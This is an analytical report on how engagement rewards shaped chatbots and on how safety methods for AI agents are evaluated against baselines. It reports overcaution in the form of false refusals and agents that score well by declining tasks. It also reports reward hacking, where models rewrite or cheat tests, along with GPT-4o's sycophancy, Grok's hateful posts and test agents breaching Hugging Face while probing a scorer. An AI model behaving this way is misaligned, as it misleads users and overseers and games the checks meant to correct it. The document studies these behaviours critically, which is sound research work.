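Meta also trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, including whether they would give a thumbs-up, react with a "love" emoji, write feedback, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Predictions of a thumbs-up and of continuing the conversation agreed well with the main reward model, but Nie and colleagues judged all of these predictions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

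Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but often give one to the final answer it leads to. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up would learn to write a long answer at once instead of asking. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they say thank you and good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up gives high scores to pleasantries and flattery. The share of positive reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict it by recognising the topic without judging the reply. A user who was already happy with earlier replies also tends to approve of the next one, whatever its quality.

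Each of these correlations holds in ordinary use but becomes misleading once a chatbot is trained to exploit it. Nie and colleagues cite the failure of version 12 as a further reason for caution, which suggests that they may have used predicted reactions as rewards in that version, though they don't say so. They settled on using predictions of whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation to help rank candidate replies when choosing examples to imitate, but not directly in reinforcement learning.

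### Safety filters and no measure of welfare

Meta's system had safety constraints at almost every stage. Safety classifiers screened new characters, users' messages, the chatbot's replies and the conversations sampled for training. The training data included safety examples, and Meta deployed only versions that passed automatic tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. CharacterFlywheel therefore can't show what the same cycle would do without these constraints.

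A filter enforces only the standards the company sets. Tech Policy Press cites a Reuters report on an internal Meta document that expressly allowed the company's Messenger chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Nie and colleagues don't say whether those standards applied to the characters in their tests.

They also publish no rate of safety violations and no measure of the product's effects on its users. Their figures on the chatbot's conduct mostly measure how pleasant it is to deal with. False refusals of harmless requests fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15 on prompts from users. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8. These figures don't show whether the chatbot became kinder to its users or flattered them more, or whether it became less preachy by dropping useless sermons or useful warnings.

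The omission matters because the depth measure counts heavy use as success. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The MIT Media Lab points out that such correlations don't establish a cause, and lonely people may simply talk to a chatbot more. But a company that optimises depth without checking how its heaviest users are doing can't tell whether that is the reason or whether heavy use harms them.

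### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model praised weak ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

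OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted by the programmer Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

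The arithmetic of combined rewards shows how that can happen. Suppose that the ratings have weight $w$ in the total and the main reward has weight $1-w$. A flattering answer scores $a$ points lower than an honest one on the main reward, but $b$ points higher on the ratings. Training favours the flattering answer when

$$w\,b > (1-w)\,a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the threshold is 25%, so training favours the honest answer at a weight of 20% and the flattering one at 30%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published no weights, but they illustrate how a modest change in the mixture can reverse the direction of training without anyone removing a safeguard. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

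### Why OpenAI's tests did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the update before release on a small group of users, who liked it. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back the next day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The tests that a model had to pass before release did not include one for sycophancy, and the company decided to go by the users' reactions.

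The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. On the second account, OpenAI knew about the problem and lacked only a measurement of it to weigh against the favourable metrics.

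Within two days, vocal users were complaining about behaviour that the test group had liked. People may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it with repetition, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. Or most users may never have minded, and the complaints may have come from an outspoken minority. OpenAI hasn't published the results of its user tests, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

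The rollback did not remove the problem completely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. We also can't tell from a collection of cases how many would have happened anyway.

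OpenAI promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts found it safer for people in distress. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. So the pressure towards engagement returned through company targets after OpenAI had taken steps to reduce it in training.

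### Do users approve of answers that may harm them?

Anthropic has measured how thumbs-up ratings relate to possible harm in real conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool to classify 1.5 million conversations, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In some, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send.

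The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

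This correlation would make thumbs-up data dangerous to train on, and it was found among real users instead of personas written to reward bad advice. The study doesn't show what such training would do, because nobody in it trained a model on the ratings. Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. The tool also mostly rated the potential for harm, since a single transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Still, the rarity of such cases is not very reassuring by itself, because Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to treat 2% of users badly and everyone else well.

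### Grok and the instruction to be engaging

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. xAI blamed an update to the code that prepares Grok's input. According to Wccftech, the company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and the faulty code was active for 16 hours.

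xAI then removed parts of the prompt to see which lines mattered, and named three. Willison (2025) reproduces the explanation. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI said that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases "to make the response engaging to the user", and to reinforce hate speech already present in the same thread.

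This case, on a public platform, only partly resembles the tweet loop in *LCO*. Grok had an instruction to be engaging but no score to raise, and nothing in xAI's account suggests that it revised its posts in response to likes or replies. Its feedback loop ran through the thread. Grok read the earlier posts, matched their tone, and added a post that the next reply could match. Of the three lines, xAI singled out the one about tone and context for making Grok follow unsavoury posts. The instruction to be engaging may have contributed little, but xAI published no counts from its tests that would settle this.

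The claim that the language model was not at fault should also be treated with caution. A prompt affects behaviour only through the model, and another model might have refused to write such posts under the same three lines. At most, xAI's tests show that the lines were necessary for the behaviour in Grok. It also suited the company to blame code it could delete.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on interviews with former employees to report that Musk promoted a metric at xAI called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok. Prompts for the company's AI companions told one character to be extremely jealous and another to leave users "wanting more right now". xAI did not respond to the reporters' request for comment. People wrote this manipulative conduct into the prompts, so it is not a side effect that a model discovered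 while raising a score. It does show that a company may ask for such conduct when it measures success by how long people use its product.

### Which failures become public

Companies choose what to disclose about their products. OpenAI and xAI explained their failures after users had noticed them. Meta described version 12 voluntarily, but that version's fault was that it failed to raise engagement. If a side effect raised engagement and users didn't notice it, neither reason for disclosure would apply, and the theory gives most reason to expect side effects of this kind. The published cases are therefore weak evidence of how common such side effects are.

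Outside investigators can supply some of the information that companies leave out. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded from the agents' records that they had mainly been trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Nobody from outside has had comparable access to the data behind the chatbot cases. Meta reports its gains only as percentages, without saying how many messages or days of use they represent.

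Each of Meta's tests compared one engagement-trained version with another, so none measured the overall effect of training for engagement. To measure it, Meta could give a third group of users a version with the same safety data, features and character instructions, but without the engagement reward. It could also ask a random sample from every group, during the test week and some months later, about their sleep, their friendships and whether they were glad they had spent time with the model. These additions would not be hard to make, because Meta already does the hardest part, which is assigning users at random.

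## Unconstrained agents as the baseline for testing safety methods

To test a safety method, researchers compare its results with an unconstrained baseline, the measured behaviour of an agent that works without the method. This baseline has to estimate what would have happened if only the method had been removed. Meta could use a similar comparison to learn what its engagement reward did, by giving some users a chatbot trained without that reward.

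For task $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ equal 1 if the agent behaves unsafely with the method and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y_i(0)$ be the same for the agent without the method. Over $n$ tasks, the effect of the method is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(0) - Y_i(1)\right].$$

A researcher can run the unconstrained agent and the agent with the safety method on the same task, which removes differences between tasks. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so a single run may not be typical of the agent. The agents may also differ in more than the safety method. If one of them gets five times as much computation, $\tau$ measures the combined effect of the method and the extra computation.

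### The constrained problem without its constraint

Reinforcement learning gives the comparison a formal version. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the problem for a model $\pi_\theta$ that writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. A reward $r$ measures helpfulness, a cost $c$ measures harm, and $d$ is the most harm allowed on average:

$$\max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

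The unconstrained baseline keeps the first half and drops the second. Training usually handles the limit by putting a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on harm and maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\right].$$

The weight on harm, $\lambda$, rises while average harm is above the limit and falls once it is below. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the unconstrained problem. *LCO*'s rule that an agent should maximise $r - e$ has the same form, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1.

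Removing a limit can only widen an agent's choice of policies, so the best unconstrained policy earns at least as much reward as the best constrained one. The difference is the reward given up to meet the limit. If the best unconstrained policy already keeps harm below $d$, the limit changes nothing, and testing the safety method on that agent will show no effect.

Researchers have long used this comparison on simulated robots. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of such tasks, records harm as a cost separate from the reward, so researchers can measure how much harm the baseline does even though it never learns from the cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight of these tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. Its unconstrained baseline is an algorithm called MPO. One of the constrained methods, MPO-PID,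 is the same algorithm with a mechanism that adjusts the penalty for harm, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of that mechanism.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought the constrained problem to language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a chatbot on people's preferences. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost. The average can meet the limit even when some answers are harmful. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement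 Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers, which made improvements easier to see. *BeaverTails* (2023) compares the model before and after Safe RLHF and reports that harmfulness scores fell on prompts designed to provoke harm. But the original model had been trained with neither the reward nor the safety constraint, so the comparison mixes the effects of both. A baseline of Alpaca-7B after ordinary RLHF on the same helpfulness data would isolate the effect of the constraint.

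A helpful-only model is the unconstrained baseline for safety training as a whole. Comparing it with the released model shows what the safety training changed, provided that both had the same helpfulness training. Plaut used this kind of baseline, agents trained on helpfulness alone, to measure how much safety persisted. Testing a helpful-only model can also show what a system could do if somebody removed its safeguards. Such a model is a poor baseline for a method that a company plans to add to a safety-trained model, because the method would get credit for preventing harm that the existing training already prevents.

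### LCO and its rivals

*LCO* avoids that problem because its vanilla agents run on the same safety-trained models as the agents that use its method, LLM-based Constraint Optimization. The method has two modules, neither of which changes the model's weights.

In the self-thought module, the model writes its own safety rules before it starts the task. A prompt instructs it to act as a safety expert and list three to five specific constraints, such as "do not delete protected files". The program then adds these constraints to the user's instruction.

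The evolutionary sampling module then has the model write several candidates for each output. The Perspective API scores tweets for safety, and GPT-4o scores actions. The model merges pairs of high-scoring candidates and rewrites low-scoring ones, and GPT-4o picks one from the enlarged pool. If every possible action looks unsafe, the agent stops.

Wan and colleagues compared LCO with two simpler methods. Self-Defense has the model check each output and try again if it judges the output unsafe. Goal Priority adds an instruction to put safety above helpfulness and refuse requests that could be unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe runs in the simulated software, followed by the helpfulness score out of 10.

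| Model | Unconstrained | Self-Defense | Goal Priority | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% / 6.24 | 9.9% / 4.57 | 7.0% / 8.41 | 7.0% / 6.24 |
| GPT-4 | 22.2% / 7.57 | 7.0% / 4.17 | 16.2% / 7.58 | 7.0% / 7.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% / 6.69 | 16.7% / 4.35 | 17.4% / 7.47 | 4.2% / 7.06 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 33.1% / 6.22 | 9.8% / 4.37 | 14.6% / 7.70 | 6.3% / 6.36 |

LCO's unsafe rate tied with Goal Priority's on GPT-3.5 and with Self-Defense's on GPT-4, although Wan and colleagues say LCO had a lower rate than every rival on every model. Goal Priority had a higher helpfulness score than LCO on all four models.

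The tweet results are also mixed. With GPT-4, toxicity tended to rise in 36.7% of runs under LCO, compared with 70.0% under Goal Priority and 76.0% without any method. With GPT-3.5 and Qwen, Goal Priority had lower rates (42.1% and 35.0%) than LCO (46.2% and 42.9%), but the samples are too small to distinguish rates this close.

### How large the effect is

LCO cut GPT-4's unsafe rate by 69%, from 22.22% without constraints to 6.99%. These rates probably represent 32 unsafe runs out of 144 and 10 out of 143. Fifteen of the sixteen published rates match a whole number of runs out of 142 to 144. The exception, Goal Priority's 16.23% with GPT-4, matches no total near that size and may be a misprint.

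With these counts, the 95% confidence interval is 16% to 30% for the unconstrained agent and 4% to 12% for LCO. The interval for the reduction is about 7 to 23 points, or 38% to 84% in relative terms. These intervals are calculated as if all runs were independent. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task would probably be more precise, but that would require the individual results.

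A second table in *LCO* tests the modules separately and gives different rates for the full method.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-thought alone | 7.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolutionary sampling alone | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Full LCO, according to the module comparison | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Full LCO, according to the main comparison | 7.0% | 7.0% |

GPT-4 with full LCO has one unsafe run in one table and ten in the other. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The tables also don't seem to describe separate experiments, because all their other figures for full LCO match. Wan and colleagues don't explain the difference.

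LCO clearly beats the unconstrained agent whichever figure is correct, but support for Wan and colleagues' claim that the modules work better together depends on which one is. If the main comparison is right, self-thought alone does as well as the full method with GPT-3.5 and probably better with GPT-4. The full method does best if the module comparison is right, but with GPT-4 it has only two fewer unsafe runs than self-thought (one against three). An experiment would need about 1,100 runs per agent, or roughly eight attempts at each task, to distinguish reliably between true rates of 4% and 2%.

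### What else differed between the agents

LCO uses much more computation than the unconstrained agent. Wan and colleagues measured this on what seems to be a set of about 70 tasks, varying how many candidates the agent starts with.

| Agent | Unsafe runs | Helpfulness | Model calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 18.84% | 6.71 | 4.6 | 1,030 |
| LCO, 1 candidate | 8.57% | 6.36 | 8.2 | 2,010 |
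| LCO, 3 candidates | 4.35% | 6.52 | 24.4 | 4,890 |
| LCO, 5 candidates | 4.29% | 6.73 | 34.5 | 6,830 |

The recommended number of candidates for LCO is three, although the description of its settings gives five. With three, LCO makes more than five times as many model calls as the unconstrained agent. Extra calls give an agent more chances to notice a mistake, regardless of any safety instructions in the prompts. A fair comparison would let the unconstrained agent write the same number of candidates and have GPT-4o choose the one that best advances the task. If that agent stayed as unsafe as before, the extra computation couldn't explain LCO's improvement.

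A single candidate achieves about 70% of the reduction with twice the tokens. The four rows probably represent 13, 6, 3 and 3 unsafe runs, so even the difference between one candidate and three may be due to chance.

The simulated software also treated the two agents differently. In the to-do list example, both agents received the same request, but the language model that simulates the software made up a different list for the LCO agent. That agent tried to delete the two tasks on its list, but both deletions failed because other workflows depended on the tasks. It reported this and stopped. It never received the error about a protected task that had caused the unconstrained agent to go wrong, so the example doesn't show how LCO would have handled that error. Such differences should average out over many tasks, but they can account for the entire contrast in behaviour between two individual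 runs. Researchers could reduce the problem by setting the contents of each simulated account in advance.

### Who grades the results

In the tweet experiment, the Perspective API both helps LCO choose which drafts to merge or rewrite and measures the outcome. Because every automatic scorer makes mistakes, a method that uses one to choose drafts will tend to favour those whose toxicity the scorer underestimates. The method's results will then look better than they should when the same scorer grades them.

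This overlap is a design flaw, but it may not have mattered much. GPT-4o makes the final choice, not Perspective. When GPT-3.5 used evolutionary sampling without self-thought, toxicity tended to rise in 55.7% of runs, about the same as the 54.5% for the unconstrained agent. If consulting the scorer were enough to lower measured toxicity, that figure should have dropped. With GPT-4 it did drop, from 76.0% to 60.5%, so the overlap may have helped there. Scoring the finished tweets with a different classifier, or asking people to rate a sample, would settle the question.

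GPT-4o selects actions and GPT-4 grades them. The two models come from the same company and may overlook the same problems. Wan and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human annotators, who agreed with its choice of action in 92.5% of cases. This supports using GPT-4o to select actions, but it doesn't test GPT-4's grading.

The helpfulness score has a different weakness. Its deductions for unsafe behaviour count safety a second time and can hide a loss of usefulness. The scoring guide allows an unsafe run at most 2 points out of 10. Suppose that GPT-4 as judge gave every unsafe run exactly 2. If $u$ is the unsafe rate and $h$ the average score of the safe runs, the overall score is

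$$H = 2u + (1-u)\,h.$$

For the unconstrained GPT-4 agent, $H = 7.57$ and $u = 0.222$, so $h$ is about 9.2. For LCO, $H = 7.28$ and $u = 0.070$, so $h$ is about 7.7. The published scores differ by 0.3 points, but among safe runs LCO would be 1.5 points less helpful. With GPT-3.5 the published scores are identical, and the same calculation gives a gap of about 1.6. The judge may not have followed its guide as strictly as this calculation assumes, but Wan and colleagues could check the gap by averaging the scores of the safe runs alone. A better measure of usefulness would be how much of the legitimate task the agent completed, regardless of safety.

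Including an agent that does nothing would also help. Its unsafe rate would be zero, lower than that of any method in the comparison, but a sound measure of usefulness should rank it last. The scoring guide in *LCO* might not, because an agent that stops without a good reason scores low, but one that stops over a well-argued safety concern can earn 9 or 10. An agent that declined every task with a plausible excuse might therefore outscore all the others. Where success means passing a set of tests, there is no need to run the idle agent, since it would pass none.

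A low unsafe rate alone doesn't distinguish an agent that works carefully from one that gives up. Self-Defense suggests how this could matter in practice. With GPT-4, it matched LCO's unsafe rate, but its helpfulness score was only 4.17. When GPT-4 compared each method's runs with the unconstrained agent's and picked the safer run in each pair, Self-Defense scored only 0.33, whereas LCO scored 0.70.

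### A plain instruction as a second baseline

An agent without any safety instruction is the right baseline for the question of whether a method does anything. A developer more often wants to know whether it does more than a sentence in the prompt. If $U$ is the unsafe rate, the total improvement has two parts:

$$U_{\text{none}} - U_{\text{method}} = (U_{\text{none}} - U_{\text{instruction}}) + (U_{\text{instruction}} - U_{\text{method}}).$$

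Only the improvement beyond what a plain safety instruction achieves can be credited to the safety method. The results in *LCO* let us separate the two effects because they include Goal Priority, which is close to a plain safety instruction. With GPT-3.5, the instruction accounts for the whole fall of 24.7 points from the unconstrained agent's result, and LCO adds nothing. With GPT-4, the instruction accounts for 6 of the 15 points and LCO for the other 9. LCO accounts for a further 13 points on Qwen and 8 on Llama. LCO therefore seems to do more than an instruction on three of the four models, though its effect is smaller than the comparison with the unconstrained agent suggests.

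In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), Meek, Cox and colleagues studied cheating on programming tasks. They tested the model Qwen3.5-27B on problems with deliberately corrupted tests, which no correct solution can pass. A model that passes must have cheated, for instance by writing in the wrong answers that the tests expect. They also tested it on the original problems, to check that a method that stopped the cheating did not make the model worse at programming.

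Without any safety method, the model cheated on 27% of the corrupted problems and solved 75% of the originals. Adding written principles against reward hacking to the prompt cut cheating to 2%. Meek and colleagues' own methods push the model's internal activity away from patterns that accompany cheating as it reasons. The best of these raised the share of originals solved to 82% and cut cheating to 0%, which is 27 points lower than the unconstrained model but only 2 points lower than the prompted one.

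Meek and colleagues report the prompt's strong result but argue that prompts are fragile. In a long session, software may condense the early instructions or the model may lose track of them, and a hostile user can try to override them. These are good reasons to want a method that doesn't depend on the prompt, but that method should be compared with the prompt under those conditions, because the prompt left almost nothing to improve on the main test.

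### When the baseline is already safe

A safe baseline causes the opposite error. No method can reduce an unsafe rate by more than the rate itself, and if the rate is low, an experiment with few runs can't detect the effect of even a perfect method. When Wan and colleagues allowed up to two software errors per run, the unsafe rate for GPT-3.5 fell from 32% to 2% under LCO. For GPT-4, it was 4.08% with and without LCO, which is probably two runs out of 49 in each case. Even if GPT-4 had had no unsafe runs with LCO, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four if LCO had no effect. The experiment therefore can't show whether LCO helps GPT-4 in that setting. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, so no method could have improved its result.

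Gallego's experiments show how much the choice of baseline can change the result for the same method. His safety method, EPO-Safe, lets an agent rewrite its instructions between rounds and tells it which steps were dangerous. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's median hidden score with EPO-Safe to the scores of his reward-only and fixed-instruction agents.

| Environment | Fixed instructions | Reflection on reward alone | EPO-Safe |
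|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky & Gold | −4 | 44 | 44 |
| Side Effects | 38 | 35 | 43 |

In Boat Race, EPO-Safe beats the agent that reflects on reward by 30 points but has no advantage over fixed instructions. In Whisky & Gold, it beats fixed instructions by 48 points but has no advantage over reflection on reward. It beats both only in Side Effects, by 5 and 8 points. Comparing it with reflection on reward isolates the effect of the warnings, since the rest of the loop is the same, while comparing it with fixed instructions shows whether a developer should use the loop at all.

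Gallego derives the warnings from the hidden score that later grades the agent. Unlike the overlap in *LCO*, this is part of what he set out to study, which is whether an agent can work out a safety rule from very sparse hints. But it means the results assume that the warnings are accurate. When he added false alarms to half of the harmless steps, the hidden score fell by an average of 15% across five environments, and by 59% in the most sensitive one.

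### How recent papers on reward hacking compare

Wu and Tang trained an unconstrained model, which learned to rewrite its tests, and a second model that could not rewrite them, a reference point most studies lack. A method can then be scored by how much of the gap between the two models it closes. Their own best method closes 77% of the gap for Phi-4-mini, both in cheating and in solving puzzles honestly. For Llama-3.2-3B, it closes 83% of the gap in cheating and 65% in honest solving. Penalising answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 flags as cheating closes 70% of the cheating gap for Phi-4-mini and 72% for Llama-3.2-3B, but only 49% of the honest-solving gap for each model.

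Wu and Tang gave every method the same number of training steps and the same settings. They also applied each method to models with no access to the tests, to measure how much it reduces performance when there is nothing to fix. Their own method barely reduced performance in those models. Suppressing the "shortcut" pattern while the model writes its answers lowered Phi-4-mini's success on the puzzles from 15.2% to 12.6%, a difference they attribute to sampling.

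The comparison of methods is less even than the shared budget suggests, because Wu and Tang describe tuning only their own method. They chose the strength of its penalty by trying several values on Phi-4-mini. The cheating rate was 24.9% at the chosen strength and 84.0% at half that strength, compared with 31.6% for the rival method. The Llama result is a better test because they had fixed the strength beforehand. The gap there was similar (15.1% against 23.6%).

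The unconstrained model can also set the limit on hacking for the repaired model. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) compares a chatbot before and after RLHF to reconstruct what the training rewarded, and splits the reconstructed reward into a legitimate part and a part that reflects hacking. One of its four remedies maximises the legitimate part while limiting the hacking part, typically to 10–20% of its level in the hacked model. This is the constrained problem again, but the limit $d$ depends on the baseline, so it doubles if the original model hacks twice as much. A percentage reduction therefore doesn't show whether the repaired model is safe enough to use.

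The table compares four of the studies on the controls discussed above.

| Control | Wan and colleagues | Wu and Tang | Meek and colleagues | Gallego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal computation | No, about five times as many calls | Same training budget | Nearly, since steering adds little | Yes, against reflection on reward |
| Grader independent of the method | Only partly | Yes, rewritten tests are easy to identify | Yes for code | No, warnings come from the hidden score |
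| Plain safety instruction | Yes, Goal Priority | No | Yes | Not with fixed instructions |
| Usefulness measured apart from safety | For tweets only | Yes, with the tests locked | Yes, on the original problems | Yes, by the visible reward |
| Repeated runs or intervals | Significance test for tweets only | No intervals for the mitigation results | 90% intervals | Three repetitions |

The controls differ greatly in how much time and computation they need. A plain safety instruction takes a few minutes to write, and running an independent toxicity classifier on existing tweets takes little computation. Repeating an experiment is harder when each run is long. The programming sessions from which Meek and colleagues built their method took about three hours each on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, the 1,100 runs needed to tell 4% from 2% would occupy one such processor for more than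 four months per agent.
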